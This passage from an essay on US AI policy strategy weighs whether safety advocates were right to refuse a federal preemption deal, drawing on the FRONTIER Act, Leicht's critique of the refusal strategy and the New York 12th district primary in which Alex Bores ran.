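Opponents had serious reasons to refuse. States were passing most of the rules, and 203 state legislators from 42 states warned in a letter that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, had already argued that states notice new problems and try out solutions while Congress does nothing, and that there was no evidence AI companies were unable to comply with state laws. Keith reports that Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Many opponents also expected a better offer if they waited, because public concern was growing.

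They were right about the offer. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, barred new state duties in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues write that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

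But the better offer has not become law, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Without him, the bill may lose the Republican votes it needs. Suppose supporting the June draft would have raised its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and a stronger law would be worth twice as much. Then refusing was the better choice only if it raised the chance of the stronger law by more than 2.5 points. The November elections probably improved the odds of getting a stronger bill through the House, but getting the president's signature is still the hardest step.

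In *The Flood*, written about a month after the draft came out, Leicht argues that safety groups had relied too heavily on refusal. He admits that he liked the draft, thinks it would almost certainly have failed anyway, and doesn't call the groups' strategy unreasonable. He objects that hardly any safety group with influence in Washington was pursuing a different one. A politician who cares about AI safety but would trade away some state powers may see the advertisements against Trahan and keep quiet.

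He traces the refusal partly to the coalition that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state laws, which included trade unions, child safety groups and populists from both parties. Most of these groups would never exchange state powers for rules on frontier AI. The fight over SB 1047 helped build such alliances. Astral Codex Ten reported that socialist magazines had become friendlier once safety advocates showed they would stand up to large technology companies. Ball, however, urged advocates not to become just another part of a broad anti-technology movement. A campaign can therefore gain allies while losing some freedom to compromise.

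Leicht's other example is the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran as a champion of AI safety. Public First, a political network connected to Americans for Responsible Innovation, spent heavily to elect him, and the industry-backed group Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Leicht mentions $19 million spent on Bores's behalf. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start.

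Leicht thinks spending by one easily recognised safety group attracts spending against it, and that opponents can cancel much of its effect with less money. The fight also made some candidates less willing to talk about AI, and congressional leaders encouraged members not to take a position. One primary is weak evidence, since Bores might have lost by more without the money. But the reaction Leicht describes fits the idea that a campaign can use up political capital, while the attention Bores gained fits Elmore's view that campaigning creates political capital.

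Many employees of AI companies are about to become rich as their employers sell shares to the public, and some will want to spend money on AI politics. Leicht would like them to support a wider range of groups, including some that conservatives trust, some that want a pause and some that would accept preemption in exchange for safety rules. These groups might disagree publicly, but he thinks that's better than backing a single agenda when nobody knows which policies are best. Opponents would also find it harder to attack AI safety as one faction's project.

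This is a sensible response to uncertainty about politics, but with more groups acting separately, the unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that one of them will launch a damaging campaign. A bad bill is less dangerous than an advertising campaign that frightens politicians away from the subject, because Congress can reject the bill. The groups could limit the risk by warning each other before they attack a legislator, even if they support different bills.

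In the new Congress, advocacy groups will have specific proposals to disagree about. Some could support Trahan's federal floor while others work with Obernolte on a version that limits state laws more but keeps the audits and incident reports. If Trump refused to sign a bill with a floor, advocates would have a compromise ready, and some Republicans would already know what was in it.
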